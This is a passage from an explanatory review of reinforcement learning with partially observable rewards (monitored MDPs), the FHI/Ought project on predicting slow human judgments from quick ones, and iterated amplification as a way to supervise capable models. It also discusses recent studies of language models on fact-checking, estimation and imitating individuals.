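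Parisi and colleagues proved that this last method eventually finds the best policy if the monitor is truthful, the agent can reach any combined state from any other, and the agent can see every environment reward under some conditions. The proof also requires the agent to keep exploring, which is the hardest condition to meet.

### The button in the corridor

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a corridor. A small coin lies at the left end, near the agent's start, and a large coin lies at the right end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button to turn on monitoring, which deducts points. The best final policy is to walk to the large coin with monitoring off, since the coin counts whether or not the agent sees its value. But the agent can't learn this without first turning monitoring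 on and losing points.

An optimistic agent fails here, as it did in the Oxford bandits. It assumes both coins are extremely valuable, takes the nearer one without pressing the button, and sees nothing that would correct its estimate. Unlike the Oxford agents, it has to travel to the button before it can ask.

The remedy in the paper is to explore without using reward estimates. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each combination of environment and monitor state. At step t it finds the least-tried one, with count N, and calculates

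β = ln t / N.

If β is above a threshold, the agent heads for that state to take that action. Otherwise it does whatever currently looks best. It learns the quickest routes from its own movements, which it can always observe. It treats states with monitoring on as places to visit like any others, so it eventually presses the button even though that looks like a waste of points.

The team tried this in eight small environments, the largest with 36 cells. Each environment had one version with visible rewards and five with different monitors. For example, one monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at random, and another offered four experts, only one of whom was available at a time. The new method was the only one of six that found the best policy in the vast majority of the 100 runs across these tests. Its advantage was not significant in River Swim, where a random current pushes the agent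 backwards.

These scores measure the policy the agent learned, tested without exploration. They leave out the cost of learning, which active reinforcement learning counts in full. In the 36-cell grid, where each request cost 0.2 points, the agent saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps and so lost about 1,500 points. The large coin was worth 1 point and took at least 11 steps to collect, so even a perfect agent could have earned only about 1,360 points in that time. The agent would have scored higher over those steps if it had never asked. Asking this often makes sense only if the trained agent will be used for much longer than it was trained.

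### When no amount of exploration is enough

Some rewards remain hidden however the agent explores. Parisi and colleagues call two monitored MDPs indistinguishable if the agent is equally likely to make any given series of observations in both, whatever policy it follows. A problem is solvable if a single policy is best in every problem indistinguishable from it. Otherwise it is unsolvable, and no learning method can be sure of finding the best behaviour. In the extreme case, which they call hopeless, the agent can learn nothing about the environment's rewards.

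Kazemipour and colleagues say more simply that a problem is unsolvable if even one environment reward is never observable. This is slightly too broad under the original definition, because if every policy visits a state equally often, the agent can find the best policy without ever seeing that state's reward.

For unsolvable problems, Parisi and colleagues proposed a minimax rule. The agent should choose the policy

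π* = arg max over π of min over m′ of E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹(rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ) | π, m′],

where m′ ranges over all the problems it can't tell apart from the real one. In practice, it gives every permanently hidden reward the lowest possible value and then finds the best policy.

Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate the rule with an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never see. The unseen thing is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The minimax agent assumes it is a snake and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

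How sensible this caution is depends on the odds. In the paper's test grid, a snake loses the agent 10 points, the gold is worth 0.1 and the treasure 1. Going left is better on average only if the chance of treasure is above about 92 percent, so caution seems reasonable. If the snake lost the agent only 1 point, the threshold would be 55 percent. An agent following the minimax rule would choose the gold in both cases, because the rule ignores probabilities. The rule also relies on the designer to specify how bad a hidden reward could be.

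### Telling "never" from "not yet"

An agent can't know at the start which rewards are permanently hidden. If it assumes too early that unseen rewards are low, it will avoid actions whose rewards it could have seen with more effort. If it keeps assuming they are high, it will keep looking for rewards that it can never see.

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, alternates between two kinds of episode. In "optimise" episodes, it assumes the worst about every reward it has not yet seen. For the others, it uses the estimated reward plus a bonus that shrinks as observations accumulate. In "observe" episodes, the agent ignores the task and tries to reveal unseen rewards. After n failed attempts to see a reward in a particular situation, its upper estimate of the chance of seeing it there is

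1 − e^(−b/n),

where b is a positive constant. With b = 3, the estimate is 95 percent after one failure, 26 percent after ten and 3 percent after a hundred, so the agent gradually loses interest. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grew only as the logarithm of the total.

The researchers proved a limit on how many steps the agent spends following a policy noticeably worse than the minimax one. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a monitor reveals a reward only one time in twenty, the limit is twenty times as high as for a monitor that always reveals it. They also showed that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable in a simpler bandit problem.

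In their main test, an agent had to reach the treasure past a snake and several cells whose rewards it could never see. A button controlled the monitoring. The algorithm learned the minimax policy even when the monitor worked only 5 percent of the time, and it needed about 30 percent fewer steps if the researchers told it in advance how the monitor behaved. With the 2024 exploration method, the agent kept entering the hidden cells because its initial guesses about their rewards were random and nothing corrected them. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that pessimistic starting values would eventually have fixed this. The test also favors pessimistic algorithms, since each hidden cell did subtract 10 points.

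The comparison on the 48 earlier benchmarks is more informative, because the agent could eventually see every reward in them. The new algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on five, although the researchers tuned its settings by hand for each environment.

### Guessing the rewards that nobody shows

Assuming the worst about everything unseen would make many agents useless. A person who has learned to water plants in the living room does not need separate instructions for the bedroom. An agent can't generalize this way from the table of averages, because the table treats each state as unrelated to the rest. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the table with a neural network, which can make similar predictions for similar states.

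The simulated robot looks after eight plants in a room of 10 by 10 cells. It earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for watering the floor. The plants can be in so many positions and conditions that a table would have to cover about 4.4 × 10²¹ states. When the robot could give up 0.2 points to see a reward, it soon learned to stop asking and came close to the best possible score.

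Next, the researchers monitored only the left half of the room. Under the 2024 definition this problem is unsolvable, because nothing the robot sees rules out the possibility that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot still watered the plants properly on both sides. The network's average squared error was almost the same for hidden rewards as for visible ones, with a ratio of 1.004. These results don't contradict the definition, because the network in effect relied on an extra assumption, that plants need the same care wherever they stand, which was true in this room.

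Then they put four cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one gave a reward of −1. The robot could see that cacti looked different, but it had never seen a reward for watering one, and it watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. The error ratio rose above two billion. Predicting +1 for a cactus worth −1 gives a squared error of only 4, so the ratio was this large mostly because the robot predicted the visible rewards almost perfectly. Its accuracy on those rewards therefore didn't reveal the mistake. A hospital could face the same problem if its assistant learned from scored notes on adult doses and then wrote unscored notes on doses for children.

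Mohammedalamen and Bowling propose a milder form of pessimism. They trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions are similar where the training data contain plenty of rewards and tend to differ elsewhere. To improve the policy, the program repeatedly draws ten models and uses only the five that give the policy the lowest ratings, or only the one that gives the lowest.

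They tested this in a room where the robot could see the results of watering ordinary plants and cacti on the monitored side, but met new kinds of plant on the other side. With a single reward model, the robot watered one new kind about four times per episode, more often than the ordinary plants on the monitored side. The researchers suspect that the network treated it as a "super-plant" because the numbers that encoded its appearance were the exact opposite of a cactus's. The cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often and watered ordinary plants 16 to 30 percent more often than before.

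This caution can leave a new plant without the water it needs, just as the minimax agent may leave the treasure behind. It also protects only against mistakes on which the models disagree. If all 500 misclassified a cactus as an ordinary plant, following even the most pessimistic one would still mean watering it.

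## Can quick judgments predict slow ones?

Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot estimated the rewards it could not see from rewards it had seen in similar places. FHI and Ought instead tried using an evaluator's first reaction as evidence of their slower judgment. A pharmacist's opinion of a drug note after thirty seconds will often be the same after two hours of checking, and a program that could predict when this happens would need only a few full checks.

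Evans and colleagues thought quick judgments might predict slow ones because people can usually give some answer whenever they have to stop thinking, and their answers tend to improve with time. A fast judgment is a good substitute for a slow one on very easy questions, where the quick answer is already right, and on very hard ones, where a person may be as unsure after ten minutes as after ten seconds.

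The team found no suitable existing data for testing whether quick judgments can predict slow ones. Film reviews, court verdicts and referees' scores for academic papers are slow judgments, but nobody had recorded the same person's quick guess. The records also didn't include the time spent, so a referee's score might reflect ten minutes of reading or two hours. The team therefore designed two tasks and collected its own judgments, once for a pilot study in 2017 and again for the dataset it published in 2018.

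### Rough estimates and political claims

In one task, called a Fermi comparison, a person reads a statement such as "weight of a blue whale in kg < 50,000" and enters the probability that it is true. The task is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for working out rough answers from a few facts. Participants may not look anything up, since a search would make the question trivial.

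Harder comparisons combine several quantities. One example is the statement that the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328,000,000. A quarter weighs a fifth of an ounce, so 2,400 of them weigh 30 pounds. Canada covers just under 4 million square miles. The product is below 120 million, so the statement is true. Few people could work this out in fifteen seconds, but many could in four minutes.

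The other task uses statements from PolitiFact, an American organisation whose staff research and rate political claims. People see a statement by a politician or journalist, with details such as who made it, and may use a search engine. One example is Mitt Romney's claim that as governor of Massachusetts he had cut the state's government, not just slowed its growth.

The researchers could check the answers in both tasks because they had computed the Fermi answers themselves and took PolitiFact's verdicts as the truth for the political statements. Answering arbitrary new questions of either kind required broad knowledge and general reasoning, which no program had at the time. The team therefore did not expect accurate predictions on every question, but hoped for algorithms that would make confident predictions where they had found a pattern and uncertain ones elsewhere.

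Participants tried to minimise their squared error. If a statement is true, an answer of 80 percent has a squared error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. An answer of 50 percent has a squared error of 0.25 whether the statement is true or false.

### The 2017 pilot

For the pilot, Evans and his collaborators recruited 250 people per task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and screened out those who failed a standard reasoning test. Each task had 500 questions, half of them true. Workers answered ten questions and could continue with another batch if at least 70 percent of their answers so far were right. They also earned a bonus based on squared error. Workers gave an answer at each of four deadlines, which were 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds for Fermi and 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds for PolitiFact.

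Accuracy, which counts each answer as either right or wrong, was higher for slower answers. On Fermi it rose from 59 percent for the quickest answers to 79 percent for the slowest, and on PolitiFact it rose from 56 to 65 percent.

Squared error tended to fall on Fermi, although only among the more accurate workers, and to rise on PolitiFact. Workers' confidence had grown faster than their accuracy. Early on they mostly answered 50 percent, and by the last deadline they mostly answered 0 or 100. Suppose a worker moves from 50 percent on every question to complete certainty. Her squared error starts at 0.25 and ends up equal to the share of questions she gets wrong. It falls to 0.21 if she is right 79 percent of the time, but if she is right 65 percent of the time, it rises to 0.35, even though she knows more than she did at the start. At 65 percent accuracy, she would minimize her error, at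 about 0.23, by giving her preferred answer a probability of 65 percent each time.

Even the most accurate fifth of workers stopped improving on PolitiFact after about 200 seconds, and most people left much of their time unused. Only 5 or 6 percent of answers crossed 50 percent in the last period, compared with 11 to 13 percent in the earlier ones.

The pilot's algorithms predicted the true answer, which stood in for what a person would conclude after very long deliberation. Evans fixed the total amount of human work, counted each true answer as seven minutes of it, and varied how the rest was split between quick and slower judgments. He concluded that the models did better when people had time for research or calculation than when nearly all the work went into the quickest guesses. The test was small, with only 500 questions per task, and did not involve predicting what any particular person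 would decide.

### The volunteers and their data

The team gave up on paid workers for the main dataset because it could not find a payment scheme that would make them try hard without tempting them to cheat. Workers might answer 50 percent to every question or look up the answers to the Fermi questions.

The researchers used social media to recruit volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. Ought's web app, ThinkAgain, gave the volunteers feedback on their accuracy and calibration. A person is well calibrated if the things she calls 90 percent likely happen roughly 90 percent of the time. The app also offered a third task, in which machine learning researchers judged how useful a paper would be for their own work and received reading recommendations in return. This was the only task about preferences, the project's ultimate focus, but too few of them took part. Ought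 later discontinued the app.

The volunteers gave three answers to each question. On Fermi they had 15 seconds for a fast judgment, another 60 to revise it into a medium one and another 180 for the slow one. On PolitiFact the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, so a slow judgment could take up to eight minutes in total, far less than the five hours or five days the team had in mind when it described the problem. Volunteers could also stop early, so a slow judgment could take only 30 seconds.

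| 2018 dataset | Fermi | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments at all three times | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Median number of questions per person | 5 | 5 |

The total is smaller than the pilot's 37,562 responses, and the volunteers spread their answers over many more questions. About 6,200 of the Fermi judgments, or a third, were slow. They average fewer than three per question and cover less than half a percent of the possible person-question pairs.

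### What the algorithms had to predict

In 2018 the target was each person's own slow judgment. Let h(q, u, t) be the probability that person u gives for question q at time t, where t is 0 for the fast judgment, 1 for the medium one and 2 for the slow one. An algorithm outputs a prediction ĥ(q, u, 2), and its error is

(1/|T|) × Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]².

The sum runs over T, the set of question-person pairs that the researchers held back for testing. The algorithm has to predict Alice's mistakes as well as her knowledge, so if she settles on 30 percent for a true statement, the ideal prediction is 30 percent.

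Every fast judgment in the data came with a slow one, but a developer on a budget would have few slow ones. To imitate this, the researchers hid most of the slow judgments in the training data. "Light" masking removed the medium and slow judgments for 60 percent of the pairs and only the slow ones for another 30 percent, so 10 percent of pairs kept a slow judgment. With "heavy" masking, the shares were 90 and 7 percent, so 3 percent of pairs kept one. Heavy masking left fewer than 200 slow judgments on Fermi.

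Most of the algorithms came from collaborative filtering, which film websites use to predict a viewer's rating from other people's ratings. The nearest-neighbour method finds people whose answers resemble Alice's and combines their answers to the question. Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives each person and each question a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining a person's list with a question's list reproduces the known answers, and then fills in the missing ones. Neither method accounts for time, so the researchers treated Alice after fifteen seconds and Alice after four minutes as two different people. Neural collaborative filtering also learns a list of numbers for each person and question, but uses a neural network to turn them into a sequence of answers, one for each of the three times.

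Hierarchical linear regression pools all the answers to a question, regardless of who gave them, and fits a straight line to how they change over time. When a question has few answers, the method relies more on the pattern across all questions.

The researchers added three baselines. One always predicts 50 percent. "Clairvoyant" is told whether each statement is true and predicts that everyone will give the true answer with full confidence. "Clairvoyant Mean" is told the same thing, but predicts the average answer people give to true statements if the statement is true, or to false statements if it is false. The table gives each method's mean squared error, so lower is better.

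| Method | Fermi, all slow judgments | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | PolitiFact, all slow judgments | PolitiFact, light | PolitiFact, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Neural filtering | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
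| Always 50 percent | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

### How much the quick judgments helped

On Fermi, hierarchical regression improved on the constant guess by 0.040 (0.138 − 0.098) with all the slow judgments, and by 0.024 (0.138 − 0.114) under heavy masking, which removed nearly all of them. It therefore kept about 60 percent of its gain. On PolitiFact it kept about 70 percent, but the gain with all the slow judgments was smaller.

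The gains are modest in absolute terms. On Fermi, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 37 percentage points for the constant guess, 31 for the best method with every slow judgment, and 34 for the same method under heavy masking. On PolitiFact, it was 37 points for the constant guess and 35 for the best method.

It is also unclear what information produced these gains. For each slow judgment in the test set, Evans and colleagues deleted the same person's medium judgment on that question from the training data, but they deleted the fast one with only 80 percent probability. The algorithm could therefore have seen the person's own quick answer in roughly one test case out of five. Using that answer was legitimate, since the study was about learning from quick answers. But the published errors average over cases with and without it, and errors in the two groups may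 have been very different. The training data could also include other people's answers to the test questions, so good results here don't imply good results on questions that nobody has answered.

The study also lacks an obvious comparison, to an algorithm trained only on the few slow judgments left after masking. Fewer than 200 slow judgments cover less than a tenth of the 2,379 Fermi questions, so such an algorithm would have had no data on most of them. The quick and medium judgments therefore probably account for most of the gain under heavy masking. This supports the idea that quick judgments can predict slow ones, although this dataset made it unusually easy to confirm.

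### What the clairvoyant baselines imply

Clairvoyant did worse than always guessing 50 percent, because people hedge and make mistakes. Its error is also the volunteers' squared error, since both are the squared difference between the person's answer and the truth. With up to eight minutes and a search engine, the volunteers scored 0.242 on PolitiFact, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to every question. This is a serious weakness in data meant to represent careful judgment.

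The errors of Clairvoyant and the constant guess together imply that the volunteers gave the right answer an average probability of about 67 percent on Fermi and about 65 percent on PolitiFact. Clairvoyant Mean's predictions are close to these averages, and its error of 0.112 on PolitiFact was lower than any real algorithm's. Evans and colleagues inferred that a model with language and reasoning skills strong enough to work out the truth for itself would make better predictions.

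In the Fermi results, however, hierarchical regression had a lower error than Clairvoyant Mean when all the slow judgments were available, even though it was not given the true answers. Other people's answers show whether a question is easy, hard or misleading. Without that information, a model given the true answer may still predict people's judgments badly.

### Why the dataset was a poor test

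Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good way to test predictions of slow judgments, partly because the fast and slow answers were too similar. The slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the team had hoped, and people who were confident at first seldom changed their minds. An algorithm can easily predict a slow answer that hardly differs from the quick one. A hospital would care more about the notes where a full check overturns the first impression, and the dataset had too few such cases. The researchers recommended tasks that need more research and in which each extra bit of work improves the answer a little, because otherwise people will not do the work without high pay.

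The researchers also found it hard to distinguish real differences between people from noise. They ranked the Fermi volunteers by performance on a random half of the data, then looked at how the same groups did on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds were equally skilled, which isn't surprising with a median of five questions per person. Collaborative filtering depends on stable differences between people, and the lack of clear ones here helps explain why a method that ignored who made each judgment did best and why neural filtering hardly beat the constant guess.

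The answers carried little information because people chose from only 20 probabilities and usually picked one between 60 and 100 percent for a true statement. Evans and colleagues suggested collecting far more answers per person, giving people practice questions first, and asking for more detailed answers than a probability, such as a written review.

Finally, there were too few questions for an algorithm to learn from their wording. Some were much harder than others, but recognising a hard question takes knowledge of language and the world. The team tried several language models and found it difficult to train them on fewer than 2,500 questions per task without overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. The researchers thought millions of questions, most of them with only fast answers, might solve this. They also considered switching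 to a task that existing language models handled well.

In later slides titled *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, the unnamed presenter described the project as a way to "spend a million dollars cleverly and get no conference paper". The million dollars looks like an exaggeration, since the FLI grant was $227,212 and also paid for other work.

### Can language models now supply the truth?

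Language models have since become the kind of system that the clairvoyant baselines stood in for. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 15 of them to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 statements, on a six-level scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The team scored the models by macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each rating equal weight.

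Standard models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Some models trained to reason before answering did better, by an average of 0.06, but one scored 0.03 lower than its standard counterpart. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46 percent of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article about the statement. When the researchers supplied summaries of such articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90. Those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so the model needed only to find the right summary and copy the rating. Much of the success in this study came from finding published answers, which is useful to a reader but is weak evidence that a model can judge a new claim.

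Choosing the correct one of six ratings is harder than choosing between true and false, as in the 2018 task. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3 was right almost 70 percent of the time when the ratings were merged into two. The pilot's workers were right 65 percent of the time with nine minutes and a search engine, although they judged a different selection of statements.

Disagreement among fact-checkers limits how high any such score can go. Users of the social network X often ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. In *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which analyzed 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only slightly more often, at 59.3 percent. The gap was wider in the earlier *@Grok Is This True?*, which was based on 100 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5 percent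 of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time.

One way to keep a model from copying a verdict is to ask it about a claim before anyone has published one. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims shortly before it released its own findings. The models made multiple errors, including wrongly placing pictures in Iran or Israel and accepting a fake council poster as official.

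Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* compared five models with web search, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on about 1,000 recent claims from users of a fact-checking platform. The models rated each claim on a five-point scale and were not unanimous on 63 percent of the claims, or 66 percent of the political ones. Most of these disagreements were by one step, and only 3 percent of claims received both "True" and "False". The study had no reference answers, so it measures consistency, not accuracy. A developer who replaced the clairvoyant baseline with such models would get similar verdicts from each on most claims, but would still have to find out which model to trust on the rest.

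Fermi comparisons are now the easier task. They take a few remembered facts and some arithmetic, and even small language models are good at numerical estimation. The models are much worse at judging how far off they might be. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) gave small commercial models questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and asked for a range that would contain the answer with a stated probability. When that probability was 99 percent, the ranges contained the answer only about 65 percent of the time. Raising the target made almost no difference for GPT-4o-mini, whose ranges contained the answer 63 percent of the time when the target was 90 percent and 64 percent of the time when it was 99 percent.

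Epstein and colleagues corrected this by measuring how far the answers fell outside the ranges on a separate set of questions, then widening all the ranges accordingly. This brought coverage close to the target, but it requires questions with known answers, which a developer lacks when slow judgments are scarce. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models tend to go wrong on the same questions, so averaging several models' estimates may not help much either.

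### Predicting a particular person's answer

The 2018 task also required the algorithm to predict how people would respond, and progress on this has been slower. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested whether language models can tell which exam questions students find difficult. They did this poorly, and larger models were not reliably better. Their estimates tended to match one another but not the students' results, partly because a model that can answer a question correctly has trouble imitating a student who can't. The study used only prompting, and training the models on students' answers might have helped. Still, the results suggest that a model could match Clairvoyant at identifying the truth without learning which questions mislead people.

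Differences between individuals have been even harder to capture. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked each person and their twin new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They defined accuracy as one minus the average distance between the two answers, with distance measured as a share of the scale.

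| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The earlier answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 compared with knowing nothing about the person. They raised the correlation more, but only to 0.20, which is still weak. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had a similar result with questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted individuals' answers correctly 58.7 percent of the time, while a table of the usual answer for each demographic group was correct 58.9 percent of the time.

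These results cast doubt on one remedy that Evans and colleagues proposed, which was to collect more answers from each person. They had attributed the lack of visible differences between people partly to having too few answers from each, but Peng and colleagues had a hundred times as many and still gained little. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because people's own answers vary with context and chance. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that this variation limits how closely any twin can match its human.

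Training a model to use a person's earlier behaviour has worked better than putting that behaviour in a prompt. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, each of whom completed several psychological tasks, such as gambles and games about sharing money. They trained a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another. They compared it with Centaur, an earlier model trained on 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 people, but never on the same person's choices in two tasks.

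The new model did better, even for people who were not in its training data. When the two tasks came from different categories, it gave the choices people actually made a probability roughly 4 to 9 percent higher than Centaur did. The advantage depended on having the same person's earlier choices as input, so the model had learned something about individuals. This kind of work may not need a bigger language model. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the behaviour of new people on familiar tasks as well as one with 70 billion, although larger models were still better on unfamiliar tasks.

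Asano and colleagues had about 440 decisions per person, compared with a median of five questions in the 2018 dataset. A typical participant finished in 36 minutes, or around five seconds per decision, so these were all fast judgments. The same number of slow judgments, at eight minutes each, would take every participant about 59 hours.

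## How does predicting slow judgments fit into iterated amplification?

Slow judgments are already expensive to collect at eight minutes each, and many important ones would take far longer. Paul Christiano developed iterated amplification to get such judgments without anybody spending that long on them. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current AI model (amplification), and a new model learns to give the same answers quickly and without help (distillation). The person then answers harder questions with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

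Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, explains how this might make a model more capable than the person it learns from. A model that imitates a person well has no new skills, but it works faster than she does, and many copies can run at once. She can direct the copies as a chief executive directs staff, and together they may manage work that she couldn't do alone.

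### One question, counted in minutes

Suppose the pharmacist wants to know whether five trials support a drug note's claim that the drug is safe for people with kidney disease. She works up to this question in three rounds:

1. She answers 1,000 small questions, such as what dose the patients in one trial received. At two minutes each, this takes about 33 hours. A first model learns to answer questions of this kind.
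2. She answers 500 harder questions, each about whether a single trial supports a claim. For each one, she asks the first model four small questions and combines the answers. This takes her six minutes per question, or 50 hours in total. A second model learns to answer these questions directly.
3. She asks the second model about each of the five trials and combines its answers into a verdict on the claim, again in six minutes.

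Without a model, the last question would take her 76 minutes: 40 for the twenty small questions, 30 for the five trials and six for the verdict. If a third model learns to give such verdicts, she can judge a whole note with five claims in another six minutes, work that would take 386 minutes by hand. Each round multiplies the deliberation behind an answer by about five, while her own time per question stays the same.

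The example assumes that the question divides neatly and that each model imitates its teacher well. Under Cotra's stricter conditions, neither step may introduce aims that the person doesn't share, and at least some people must be able to keep extending their abilities by delegating. She thought the finished model could run on about as few resources as any other, but left open whether developers would have enough resources to train it.

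### ALBA and the price of a clever overseer

Christiano's earlier proposal, ALBA (2016), has the same structure, except that the person and her helpers score a new agent's actions. The agent learns to get high scores, and copies of it then help her score the next agent.

The overseer has to be more capable than the agent it trains, which it achieves by calling the previous agent many times. Evaluating an action therefore takes much more computation than choosing one. If it takes twenty times as much, scoring every action during training takes about 21 times as much computation as running the agent alone, which by Evans's standard is too much to compete with clicks. Scoring one action in a hundred adds only 20 percent to the computation needed to run the agent.

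ALBA therefore required an agent that could learn from rewards it rarely sees. Christiano described this problem in his essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Feedback still takes resources when machines do the evaluation, though fewer than when humans do it.

### What Go has and deliberation lacks

Evans listed the Go program AlphaGo as related work in his slides on slow judgments, because its neural network imitated both human experts and the program's own slow search. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) described AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, as a working example of his method. AlphaGo Zero picks each move after 1,600 steps of tree search, guided by a network that suggests promising moves and predicts the winner. The network learns to suggest the moves that the search chooses, and its better suggestions make the next search stronger. In Christiano's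 terms, the search is the amplification and the network's training is the distillation.

The analogy with Go fails because every game of Go has a winner, even if both sides play badly, and that result corrects the network's predictions. No such result exists for deciding how much emphasis a drug note should put on a rare side effect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) critique that includes Christiano's replies. He imagined a network that plays Go a little better the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, runs it for longer, and repeats the process. If the original network stops improving at some point, its successors will stop there too, because the process has no outside measure of good play.

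Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He expected people given that much time to reach good enough answers eventually. The early plateau among PolitiFact workers in the slow-judgment pilot gives some reason to doubt this, though those workers had nobody to help them.

### Where slow judgments come in

While the model is still too weak to help, a person's assisted answer is just her own considered answer. At that stage, Ought wrote on its project page, "the distillation step is similar to predicting slow judgments". Ought hoped that algorithms developed on its data would also be useful for distillation in general.

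Both projects train a fast program to imitate a target that is slow to produce. Both also need the program to detect when it may be wrong. Ought wanted a system that would recognise an unfamiliar question and then ask a person for guidance or do something known to be safe. Calibration matters even more in iterated amplification, because later answers depend on earlier ones.

The two differ in most other respects:

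| | Slow-judgment project | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the costly answer | A person working alone for up to eight minutes | A person working with copies of the model |
| Evidence for the prediction | Other human answers, many of them quick | The question and any material that comes with it |
| Use of the trained model | Testing its predictions | Helping to answer harder questions |
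| Rounds | One | Many |

The slow-judgment project had no amplification step and no repetition. Even its resemblance to the first round of Christiano's procedure is loose in practice, because that procedure starts with questions a person finds easy, while FHI and Ought wanted questions that already required long thought.

In the 2018 report, Evans and colleagues wrote that a system making thousands of human-like slow judgments per second could have superhuman abilities while people could still interpret it. They did not explain how to get from their dataset to such a system, and their best predictions fell well short of what a reliable first round of iterated amplification would need.

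### An experiment with no people in it

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the full cycle. They call the expert H and the learning model X, and run four processes at the same time:

1. H answers sample questions by asking X a series of subquestions and combining the answers. The program records every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H will ask and what final answer H will give.
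3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly, without subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can handle only the simplest questions. X learns those answers, which lets H handle slightly harder questions, and so on.

H′ is meant to save the expert's time. It learns only how to divide questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning the whole task. Unlike the slow-judgment algorithms, H′ also predicts the short steps that lead to the final answer.

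The five test tasks were all computational puzzles. One was finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. In another, a fixed rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the question is where an item ends up after, say, 40 moves. H asks X where the item is after 20 moves, then where an item in that position would be after 20 more. X eventually has to answer the whole question in one step.

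X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, depending on the task, and about twice as much computation per question as that model.

All of those calls went to H, a short program that the researchers wrote for each task to stand in for a person. It always divided questions correctly. OpenAI explained in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) that a real person would have introduced complications and that it planned to involve people later. At a minute per call, a person would have needed 400 hours to handle the 24,000 calls for the shortest-path task, and Christiano and his co-authors expected realistic tasks to need many more.

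The experiment is good evidence that a model can train itself using a correct method of dividing questions, without ever seeing the final answers. It leaves open whether people can supply such a method for questions like the pharmacist's, as the researchers also noted.

### Three projects for other people

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, noted that this was still the only paper to have implemented the method. They proposed three further projects, which they were not working on themselves but hoped others would take up.

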